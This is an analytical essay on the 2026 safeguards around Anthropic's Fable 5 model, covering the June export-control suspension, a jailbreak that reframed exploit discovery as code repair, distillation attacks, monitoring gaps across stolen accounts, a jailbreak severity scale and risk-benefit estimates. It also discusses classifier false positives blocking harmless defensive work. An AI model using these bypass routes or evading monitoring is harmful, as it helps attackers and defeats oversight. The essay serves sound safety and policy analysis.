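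The rule lasted less than three months in its original form. On 1 September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced that business customers would be able to keep the stored data in cloud systems they control. The new scheme was due to start in phases in the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention, which left Anthropic without a stored record of their use. Anthropic also warned in the announcement that attackers had stolen business customers' credentials and that such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

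On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could now keep their prompts and responses on their own servers. Automated monitoring runs in the customer's cloud, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. This arrangement is better for monitoring than zero retention and protects privacy more than the original rule did. But if the monitoring runs separately for each customer, it can't connect requests that an attacker has spread over several stolen accounts, unless some information about them also reaches Anthropic. A thief who has broken into the customer's cloud might also be able to tamper with the records, which was much harder when Anthropic held them.

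Anthropic's distillation classifiers are most likely to detect high-volume use, such as the 16 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies. Kaunismaa and colleagues needed only about 4,000 answers from the safeguarded Claude to get their result. A business could easily send that many harmless questions for ordinary reasons. The classifiers also can't detect what a customer does with the answers, since the training takes place on the customer's own machines.

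Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that developers could reserve some scientific abilities for vetted users, or check customers' identities to help detect such attacks. They don't expect a perfect defence, and the resellers' suppliers already recruit people to pass Anthropic's identity checks.

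## The June 2026 suspension and how to judge the severity of a bypass

Some attacks will get past any classifier guard, so Anthropic's argument needs a fifth premise, that the company notices breaches and fixes them before they do serious harm. Three days after Fable 5's public release, a reported bypass led the US government to act against the model. Anthropic fixed the bypass, but most of the dispute was about whether it had been serious.

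### How the models went offline and came back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws it had at first refused to look for. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). He told them his researchers had obtained "information that could be used in cyberattacks". *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions reports that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model.

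On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that certain exports now require a licence. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the letter covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The government had never used such powers to restrict an AI model before. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

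On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the decision in a letter quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models", which is close to the fifth premise.

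### What the researchers had done

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the researchers' paper after Anthropic sent it to her for her opinion. She describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted, and asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review it for security problems, which Fable refused to do. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code, and turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs in several manual steps. Anthropic adds that in one case Fable produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

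Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in the report. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had got slightly past the guard, into the safety margin, and had exposed no capability unique to Mythos.

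Moussouris thought the researchers had simply used the model as a defender would. Defenders need to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and she argued that blocking this would make the model worse at defence. Fortune (2026) reported that she found the technique easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails", although in her own post she denied that asking for repairs and tests is a bypass. These statements are compatible if she meant that the researchers got past a refusal but obtained only ordinary defensive work.

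CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter is good evidence of how much defenders valued the models, but it provides little evidence about the technique itself, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not yet read the paper.

The government gave much less detail. According to CNAS, it described the bypass as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence". CNAS writes that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

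There is a reasonable case for acting quickly. Fable has the same weights as Mythos, so a technique that reliably defeats the guard would give the public something close to the restricted version. Three days after the launch, officials could hardly have known how broadly this technique worked. But this argument applies mainly to Fable, and the order also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. Concern about foreign access would better explain why the order included Mythos 5, but the report that officials suspected Chinese access rests on a single unnamed source.

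### What the comparison with weaker models leaves open

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in the report were harmless. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers used it on known flaws and on flaws they had planted. If weaker models can solve every task in a test, the test can't show whether the technique would unlock an ability that only the stronger model has.

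A more informative test would apply the technique to tasks that separate the models, such as exploiting the Firefox crashes. Mythos 5 can exploit most of them and Opus 4.8 very few. If Fable's score stayed near Opus's, the technique would be as minor as Anthropic says, but if it rose towards Mythos's, the government would have been right to worry. Anthropic's account of the episode reports no such test. The guard might well have stopped an attempt to exploit the crashes this way, since it flagged nearly all the attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome, but nobody had disguised those attempts as repairs.

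The exploit demonstration is also harder to dismiss than the rest. Anthropic's July list of what the guard should block includes exploit development, with no exception for easy exploits. So the guard failed to block something it was supposed to stop, even though the result gave an attacker nothing new.

Anthropic's later decisions support its view of finding flaws. Since 1 September, Fable 5.1 has let everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is most of what the researchers had obtained. Anthropic still blocks users from writing exploits, but it probably would not have allowed the search for vulnerabilities within three months if it had thought that ability dangerous in itself.

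### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that recognises the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says Fable may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but too little to help an attacker.

The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. Anthropic did stop the reported technique, so she was too pessimistic about a fix, but she was right that it would weaken the model for defence. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) reported that the company was still working to reduce false positives in secure coding. Anthropic addressed the problem for professionals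 by letting them apply for versions with fewer blocks.

This drawback is hard to avoid because a repair reveals information about the flaw. Someone who compares the code before and after the repair can often work out what was wrong with it, and Anthropic acknowledges that attackers sometimes build exploits this way. A guard that lets Fable repair unfamiliar code therefore can't fully prevent users from learning about that code's flaws.

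The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, since it belongs to the department that had imposed the controls. But Anthropic gave no figures from the tests, and the praise covered the old safeguards, which the department had just found inadequate. If those were already extraordinarily strong, it is hard to see why a bypass of this kind justified the suspension. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement does not attribute the figure to CAISI.

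The 99% figure covers one technique, and Anthropic had the report when it trained the classifier. As Anderson argued about operating systems in 1972, repairing the flaws that testers find doesn't show how many are left. We could learn more if people who knew the technique, but not how Anthropic trained the classifier, tried to adapt the technique to new kinds of code and new wordings. The lower the block rate on their versions, the more likely it would be that the classifier had mostly learned the examples instead of learning to recognise the behaviour.

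An outside test after the return gives some evidence about other techniques. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but two of Fable's main rivals, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could each be broken for less than $300. The test is more useful than the 99% figure because FAR.AI chose the attacks and tested all four models under the same conditions. A better-funded attacker might still break Fable.

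There will almost certainly be more jailbreaks. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST published a proof in June that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Such a proof doesn't show how long the next jailbreak will take to find, but CNAS gives two reasons to think it could be found quickly. In February AISI developed an automated method that gradually improves an attack using only the guarded model's responses. In April AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

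### How long a breach stays open

Whether repairs can keep up depends on two lengths of time. Suppose an attacker needs $F$ days to find a technique, which then works for $O$ days until Anthropic has noticed and blocked it. If the attacker immediately starts looking for another, the share of the time in which they have a working technique is

$$\frac{O}{F + O}$$

Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt its method to an updated guard. The new classifier was ready 18 days after the June order. The table uses these two figures and adds a slower attacker and a faster repair for contrast.

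| Days needed to find a technique | Works for 1 day | Works for 18 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 78% |
| 60 | 2% | 23% |

An attacker who needs five days would thus have a working technique most of the time if every repair took as long as in June. The real share of time could be lower, since part of the 18 days was spent on negotiations and a single repair may block several techniques. It could also be higher, because the calculation covers only one attacker and the 18 days don't include the time before anyone noticed. In June the delay exposed nobody because Fable was offline, but Anthropic can't take a model offline for every jailbreak without making the product useless to its customers.

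Other incidents show that noticing a breach can take much longer than closing it. The contractors who got into Mythos Preview had access for about two weeks before Anthropic heard of it, and Anthropic then cut them off within 90 minutes. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used their stolen key for about three weeks. Neither group had to bypass a classifier. Anthropic can revoke a stolen key in minutes, but it may have to retrain a classifier to stop a jailbreak that any account can use.

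Anthropic learned of the contractors' access from an outside tip, and the Amazon technique also came from people outside the company. So the fifth premise depends partly on whether the people who find jailbreaks report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Jassy rang the Treasury Secretary, which most researchers can't do. In response to the June events, Anthropic opened its HackerOne programme and said it would create a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. This should speed up the response to reports, but it doesn't help when a criminal keeps a technique secret.

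Real misuse would be the best evidence of how quickly Anthropic notices a bypass. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable among the operations it disrupted up to August 2026, though it did notice Zhipu's failed attempt to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills. That record ends before versions 5.1 and 5.2 came out, and it contains no successful jailbreak of Fable from which to measure a detection time. The fifth premise therefore has some support on repair, since Anthropic has shown that it can block a technique within weeks of learning about it, but very little on detection, since there is no public measurement of how long a secret technique would go unnoticed.

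### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The June dispute lasted as long as it did partly because the two sides had no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is. For nearly two decades, software engineers have had a common 0-to-10 scale for ordinary flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a similar scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

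The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) has five levels: none (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | nothing new | expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
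| Breadth | how many targets or kinds of attack it works on | a single vulnerability | many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | how much effort it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | much skilled prompting and many retries | works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | already public, or as good as public |

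Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using AI models. A jailbreak that only an expert prompter can use might still let that person do far more than their own knowledge of security would allow.

The assessors add up the four scores and convert the total into a level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding points has the effect of multiplying risks. If each point stood for a threefold increase, for example, two extra points would make a jailbreak 3 × 3 = 9 times as serious. Multiplying seems appropriate because even a very dangerous technique poses little risk if nobody can find it.

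The one exception to the adding is when the capability gain is zero. The assessors then stop there and give the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

The calculated level is a minimum. Assessors may not lower it, but they may raise it if they think the calculation understates the danger. They might raise it for a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon, or one that becomes much worse in combination with another. They might also raise it because of a single answer, such as one that reveals a new and critical flaw in widely used software.

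### The same jailbreak at two different times

Anthropic illustrates the scale with the Log4Shell flaw. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and made it find Log4Shell before any other tool could. The attacker would have gained a way into a huge number of systems whose owners didn't know about the flaw. The jailbreak might score low for breadth, since a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero, but assessors could raise its severity level because of what the model had found.

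Now suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same answer. Log4Shell is public and every scanner detects it, so the attacker gains nothing and the level is CJS-0. The level fell because other tools can now find the vulnerability, not because the model behaved any better.

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon technique would also have zero capability gain and be rated CJS-0, which Anthropic calls "informational", even though it took two models offline worldwide. But if an assessor gave it even one point for capability gain, the other axes would also affect the rating. The request was simple and easy to think of, and it worked on several flaws, although the manual steps would lower the score for ease of weaponisation. The rating therefore depends heavily on one judgement about what attackers could already do.

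### Who sets the baseline

That judgement is hard because whether another tool could do the same thing is rarely a yes-or-no question. A weaker model may find a flaw once in a hundred attempts, among many false alarms that an expert has to sort out. The draft gives the jailbroken model a lower capability gain if its answers are unreliable, and assessors would have to apply the same standard to the weaker models. In its June comparison, Anthropic reported that these models "could" find the flaws, but not how many attempts they needed or how many false alarms they produced.

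It is also unclear which tools should count in the comparison. The draft compares a jailbreak with tools and information that attackers already have, including other widely available models. FAR.AI could jailbreak two leading models for under $300 each. If assessors count what those models can do once jailbroken, the least protected model lowers the severity rating of every jailbreak of other models. If they don't, they overstate what an attacker gains from Fable, because a real attacker would use the model that is cheaper to jailbreak.

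The baseline also rises over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, now performs about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated attacks. A complete jailbreak of Fable 5 might therefore score much lower for capability gain today than in June, even though it would give an attacker the same abilities. That makes sense if the scale is meant to help Anthropic decide which jailbreak to fix first, since fixing one that adds nothing to what attackers can already do protects nobody. But the scores would be a misleading measure of overall danger, because they could fall while attackers became more capable.

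### Who does the scoring

The rule against lowering a level stops a company from downgrading an embarrassing result after the calculation, but the company can still give low scores on the axes, and a single zero for capability gain ends the process. Resilient Cyber warns that people will doubt the credibility of a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates. It would prefer to move the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing its own scoring system for AI. Resilient Cyber is written by a founding member of that project, but the conflict of interest he describes is real. In June Anthropic would have been scoring the jailbreak that had taken its most important product offline.

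CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and then assess its severity. This would provide the independent comparison that was missing in June. CNAS also proposes a different set of axes, one of which is whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. That axis would capture AISI's progress against Fable 5 from single answers to parts of longer attacks. But a government can have its own reasons to exaggerate or play down a threat, so it too would need to publish its evidence.

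According to Resilient Cyber, CVSS has often misled its users because it rates a flaw without considering whether anyone is exploiting it or what the affected computer does. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced its CVSS-based repair deadlines with a method that considers more context. Resilient Cyber expects the same problem with jailbreaks, because their severity depends heavily on whether the model is answering customers' questions or controlling a company's servers. This objection is strongest when an outsider hijacks somebody else's AI system. It matters less for Fable's guard, because a criminal who gets an exploit from Fable can use it anywhere.

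Anthropic has already started to use the scale's terms. In September it said it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, the top level of the scale, for Fable 5 or 5.1. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the ratings are based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. A common scale would spare governments from translating between companies' private ratings, but the ratings would not be independent if each developer still scored its own models.

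## Whether the remaining risk justifies wider release

Anthropic released Fable expecting that some attackers would eventually get past the guard. The sixth premise is that the harm they do will be smaller than the benefit of giving everyone the model, and that no other way of releasing it would have been better. Jailbreak tests provide only part of the evidence needed to judge this. If experts need two days to get part of an attack past the guard, someone still has to estimate how many criminals would spend that long and how much damage they could do.

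### From a jailbreak test to an estimate of harm

In fields such as defence, a company justifies the use of a dangerous system with a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), following a British military standard, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it isn't capable of serious harm, which is roughly what OpenAI argued for gpt-oss. Anthropic can't argue this for Fable, so its case has to depend on the safeguards.

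AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the work into five steps:

1. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. It lists the safeguards, including limits on who gets access and measures to keep the others effective over time.
3. It collects evidence that they work, partly from outsiders.
4. It plans regular retests, because new jailbreaks keep appearing.
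5. It decides whether all this is enough and writes down why, so that outsiders can criticise the reasoning.

Anthropic has published mostly evidence of the kind in step 3 about Fable's guard, and has said less about what the guard must achieve. At the launch, it cited its earlier condition that safeguards be "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", but that condition doesn't specify the attackers or how often the guard may fail.

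*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use test results to reach a decision. Its imaginary attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who must work for at least two weeks to have any chance of causing large-scale harm. Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. Testers try to get the answers despite the safeguards, and the developer tracks how many requests each tester fulfills over time.

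Constant bans would interrupt the testers, so the developer lets them continue and adds a time penalty whenever it would have closed their account. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

The developer then estimates how patient attackers are. Let $a$ be the number of attempts in a year and $D$ the damage from a successful one. Let $f(t)$ describe how much time attackers are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ the chance of success after time $t$. The yearly risk is

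$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

The developer calculates $R$ for a world without the model and for a world with the guarded model. The difference is the harm the release adds.

In this calculation a guard reduces risk by costing attackers time. If an attacker makes $r$ requests at a rate of $Q$ a day, and needs extra time $E(r)$ to get them past the guard, then

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

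Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers from a model and can use three a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If safeguards add 40 days, the attacker has the same chance of success after 60 days as they would have had after 20, but many attackers will have given up by then.

The risk can jump after release if somebody shares a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with example figures and found that the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, because attackers still had to finish their projects. Their hypothetical developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict the model within one month of detecting the problem, which leaves up to two months to detect it. Anthropic needed 18 days for its new classifier in June, but nobody outside the company knows how long Anthropic would take to notice a secret jailbreak.

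Only $E(r)$ comes from the jailbreak tests. Tests of the AI model's abilities help estimate $p(t)$, and experts have to guess most of the rest, including how many people will try and when they will give up. Clymer and colleagues admit that the inputs are highly uncertain and that some of the risk model's assumptions are false, but they think an uncertain risk model is generally better than none. The calculation also shows which guesses matter most.

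The model suits cybersecurity less well than slower kinds of harm. Clymer and colleagues say their safety case is hard to make where a few requests can do serious damage or where the damage comes quickly. An attacker with a working exploit may use it the same day, so a one-month response would be far too slow. Fable's attackers also include gangs and governments with much more money and patience than the novice in the example.

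### A worked comparison

A simpler formula contains the same main ingredients:

$$\text{added harm} = N \times p \times H$$

If $N$ serious attackers try in a year, each has a chance $p$ of getting through before Anthropic stops them, and each success does $H$ more harm than the attacker could have done with other tools, then the expected added harm that year is $NpH$. Release is justified if its benefit is greater than this harm and no alternative has a larger net benefit.

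All the figures in this example are invented. If 500 serious attackers try in a year, 2% get past the safeguards, and each success does $5 million of extra harm, the ten successes add $50 million of harm. If Fable's users gain $400 million over the same year, the release is clearly worthwhile. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low guess | High guess | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
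| Serious attackers | 200 | 2,000 | $20 million to $200 million |
| Chance that each gets through | 0.2% | 40% | $5 million to $1 billion |
| Extra harm from a success | $50,000 | $100 million | $500,000 to $1 billion |

Doubling any input doubles the answer, so the most important input is the one we know least about, which is the extra harm from a success, $H$. It could be close to zero if the attacker would have done just as well with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download. It could be very large if Fable wrote an exploit for a popular program that no other available model could have written. Better jailbreak tests would narrow the range for $p$ but not for $H$. To narrow the range for $H$, developers need to give the same attack tasks to people using only the weaker models.

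The average chance of getting through can also be misleading, because attackers' successes aren't independent. Suppose there is a 97% chance of a normal year, in which 0.5% of attackers get through, and a 3% chance of a year in which a universal jailbreak spreads and half get through. The average is still about 2%. But the bad year costs $1.25 billion, about three times the benefit, and accounts for roughly three-quarters of the expected harm. If Anthropic blocked the jailbreak after a month, and attackers struck at a steady rate, the bad year would cost a little over $100 million. Faster detection could therefore be worth more than a better block rate in normal years.

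### Why biology is different

In cybersecurity, open models reduce the harm that can be attributed to Fable. In biology, however, Anthropic reported in August that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor abilities "they could not find anywhere else". A malicious actor who succeeded even once could also cause a catastrophe.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year.

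If safeguards removed 98% of that increase, 24 expected deaths a year would remain. This average is misleading, because nobody would die in almost every year, but in about one year in 4,000 a catastrophe would kill 100,000 people. Only part of the remaining risk would come from Fable, since the forecast covers language models in general. Ten successful cyberattacks a year might reveal that the safeguards were weaker than expected, but Anthropic couldn't correct its estimate for biology this way, because the first successful attack could be the catastrophe.

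Such forecasts are uncertain. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions with the result of a randomised trial on whether language models improve people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, did better than the biosecurity and virology experts. Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak after learning the results. They also thought that if a later trial found a fivefold improvement in skill, an outbreak would be about twice as likely. Estimating the risk of an outbreak therefore still depends heavily on judgment, even after a careful experiment.

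Defenders have more time to stop a biological attack because the attacker has to make and test the material, which may take weeks or months. Closing the attacker's account could still interrupt that work. But this helps less against a government laboratory. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes, and a state won't abandon such a programme because a safeguard delays it by another 40 days.

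On this comparison, Anthropic was right to block almost all biology requests at launch. The looser safeguard it introduced in August is harder to judge, because the company didn't publish how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses.

### The cost of blocking harmless work

The harm comparison can also help a developer decide how strict to make a guard. In the earlier example of a classifier's threshold, the first tightening blocked about 110 harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stopped, and the second blocked about 1,400. Suppose each blocked harmless request costs the user $10. Stopping one more harmful request then costs about $1,100 at the first tightening and about $14,000 at the second.

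If one in 1,000 of the harmful requests that get through leads to $5 million of extra harm, each causes $5,000 of extra harm on average. At that level, the first tightening is worthwhile but the second isn't. In biology, where the average harm might be far higher, both could be worthwhile.

For some users, $10 is much too low. Kahn (2026) reported in *'Fix this code'* that about 100 security professionals, including people from Nvidia, Google and Adobe, had signed the June letter against the export controls. The letter called it dangerous to take the best capabilities away from defenders without a good reason. If a false positive delays repairs to a hospital's software, the guard has made an attack more likely.

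The letter also argued that Anthropic's models are "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons. This weakens the first argument, because if other models are just as good, defenders lose little when they lose access to Fable. We have to measure the benefit and the harm against the same alternatives.

A guard can resolve this difficulty by blocking exploits and allowing defensive searches. The stronger model's main advantage is in completing exploits, so the guard withholds that advantage but still lets most defenders find and repair flaws. Fable 5.1 moved toward this approach. Such a guard still hinders testers who need exploits to show that a flaw is serious.

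Biologists lose more because of the safeguard. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic parts of snake venom. Similar research today could easily trigger the safeguard. The company acknowledged in August that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Counting blocked requests can't measure this loss, since researchers who expect a block may never ask, and nobody knows which treatments would have come sooner without the safeguard.

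### The alternatives to an open release

A release can do more good than harm and still be the wrong choice. The next table extends the invented example to the other options. Figures are in millions of dollars for the first year, and the last two columns show the benefit minus the added harm.

| Option | Benefit | Added harm at $5 million a success | Surplus | Surplus at $20 million a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
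| Open release with a guard | 400 | 50 | 350 | 200 |
| Vetted users only | 100 | 5 | 95 | 80 |
| A weaker model for everyone | 250 | 10 | 240 | 210 |
| Anyone who proves their identity | 300 | 15 | 285 | 240 |
| Open release three months later, with half the chance of getting through | 300 | 19 | 281 | 225 |

If a success does $5 million of extra harm, open release is the best option. At $20 million, the benefit of open release is still twice its harm, but three of the four alternatives do better. Anthropic therefore has to show that Fable is useful and hard to misuse, and that the other options would have given up too much of the benefit.

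Anthropic has a good argument against limiting the model to vetted users. More than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered the fallback, and Anthropic says Fable performs as well as Mythos in those sessions. Restricting the whole model would have denied it to the users in all those sessions because of dangers in a few fields.

The public already had Opus, a weaker model, so the benefit of releasing Fable is only what it adds to Opus. The ideal alternative would be a new model with Fable's general abilities but without the dangerous ones. Moonshot's attempt to filter out hacking material suggests that nobody can yet make such a model for programming.

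Identity checks help mainly by making it hard for banned users to return, which is why the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' example uses a government-backed login. Anthropic's checks are weaker because resellers can recruit people to pass them. Stricter checks would exclude some honest users, so it seems better to require proof of identity only for work in the dangerous fields, as Anthropic now does through its two verification programmes. This lets people doing other work, such as novelists, use Fable without showing a passport, and vetted security testers meet fewer blocks.

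Delaying a release helps only if something improves during the wait. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise biology guard would have delayed Fable's release by weeks or months. Launching with a very broad block was a sensible way to avoid this delay, because programmers could use the model before there was a guard precise enough for biologists' work.

Moonshot published the weights of a comparable model about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Waiting until then to release Fable would have given defenders more time to repair their software and reduced what Fable added to an attacker's options. Waiting longer would have protected much less, because attackers could already use the open model without safeguards.

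### The positions in June

At the launch, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* described Fable's risks as comparable to those of models already deployed across the industry. That comparison concerns added harm and doesn't establish that the total harm is acceptable. Ten companies could each release a model no worse than the others, and attackers would then have ten chances to find a weak safeguard.

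David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's view. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Sacks replied that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is almost certainly serious.

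Sacks was concerned with what someone could do with the full model, whereas Anthropic was describing what the researchers had obtained. The published evidence doesn't show whether the researchers could also have used the technique to obtain the exploits that only Mythos can write.

Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, found the visible cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but thought Anthropic was entitled to use them. His main objection was to the hidden limits on AI research, which Anthropic soon made visible. He also thinks an open ecosystem is safer in the long run than control by one company. The harm formula includes misuse by attackers but not the danger of concentrating power in a company or government. Open weights would reduce that concentration, but nobody could then enforce safeguards on every copy.

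Mowshowitz (2026) raises a different objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he calls the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". Anthropic hopes its example will raise other companies' standards, but he thinks it is also drawing them into a race towards superintelligence, which isn't worth it if the standard is too low. If he is right, releasing Fable has a downside that its guard can't reduce, since a successful product helps pay for more dangerous models.

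### The pause in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic had found that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

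The release pause was separate from the decision that drew most of the attention, a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the training delay. The release pause applies to new models, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier with a guard that blocks far fewer requests than before.

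The pause is consistent with the claim Anthropic made in June, because safeguards that are good enough for Fable may be too weak for its successor. If a new model triples the harm from each successful misuse, its safeguards must cut the chance of success to a third of what it was to keep the added harm the same.

The decision is also evidence that Anthropic will delay a product when it isn't satisfied with the safeguards. The company had a commercial reason to release the models, and Amodei acknowledged that the delays were costly. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors at least didn't react badly.

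Outsiders can't check the decision because Amodei's announcement didn't specify the required standard or how far the classifiers fell short of it. They also can't tell whether Anthropic applied the same standard to Fable 5.2, or whether it will have met the standard when it ends the pause.

### Who should judge

Anthropic knows the model and its safeguards best, but it earns the revenue from a release while other people would suffer most of any harm. Legal liability could correct part of this imbalance. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI regulations, but neither he nor Mowshowitz thinks liability is enough to ensure safety. Victims often can't tell which model helped an attacker, and no company could fully compensate the victims of an epidemic.

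Governments can test models from several companies and may have secret information about who is trying to attack. In June, Anthropic promised to give US agencies early access to its strongest models and their safeguards. Such promises can lapse, and in September the company released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI.

In a June statement, Anthropic supported giving government the power to block unsafe releases under a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and complained that the order against Fable gave no details of the security concern. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, evaluators who work inside AI companies, and outside testing by government agencies or organisations those agencies license.

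Independent auditors could reduce the influence of both company profits and politics, but they need access. Simula found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results in Anthropic's system card. Anthropic has since given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access". Clymer and colleagues say jailbreak testers should own no shares in the developer and gain nothing from a release, and the same condition would suit auditors.

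Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A yearly audit can check how a company makes its decisions, but it is too infrequent to approve each guard. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026 and changed what the guard blocked between versions. Each major change would need its own test before release, and the auditor could later check that the company had run the tests and acted on the results.

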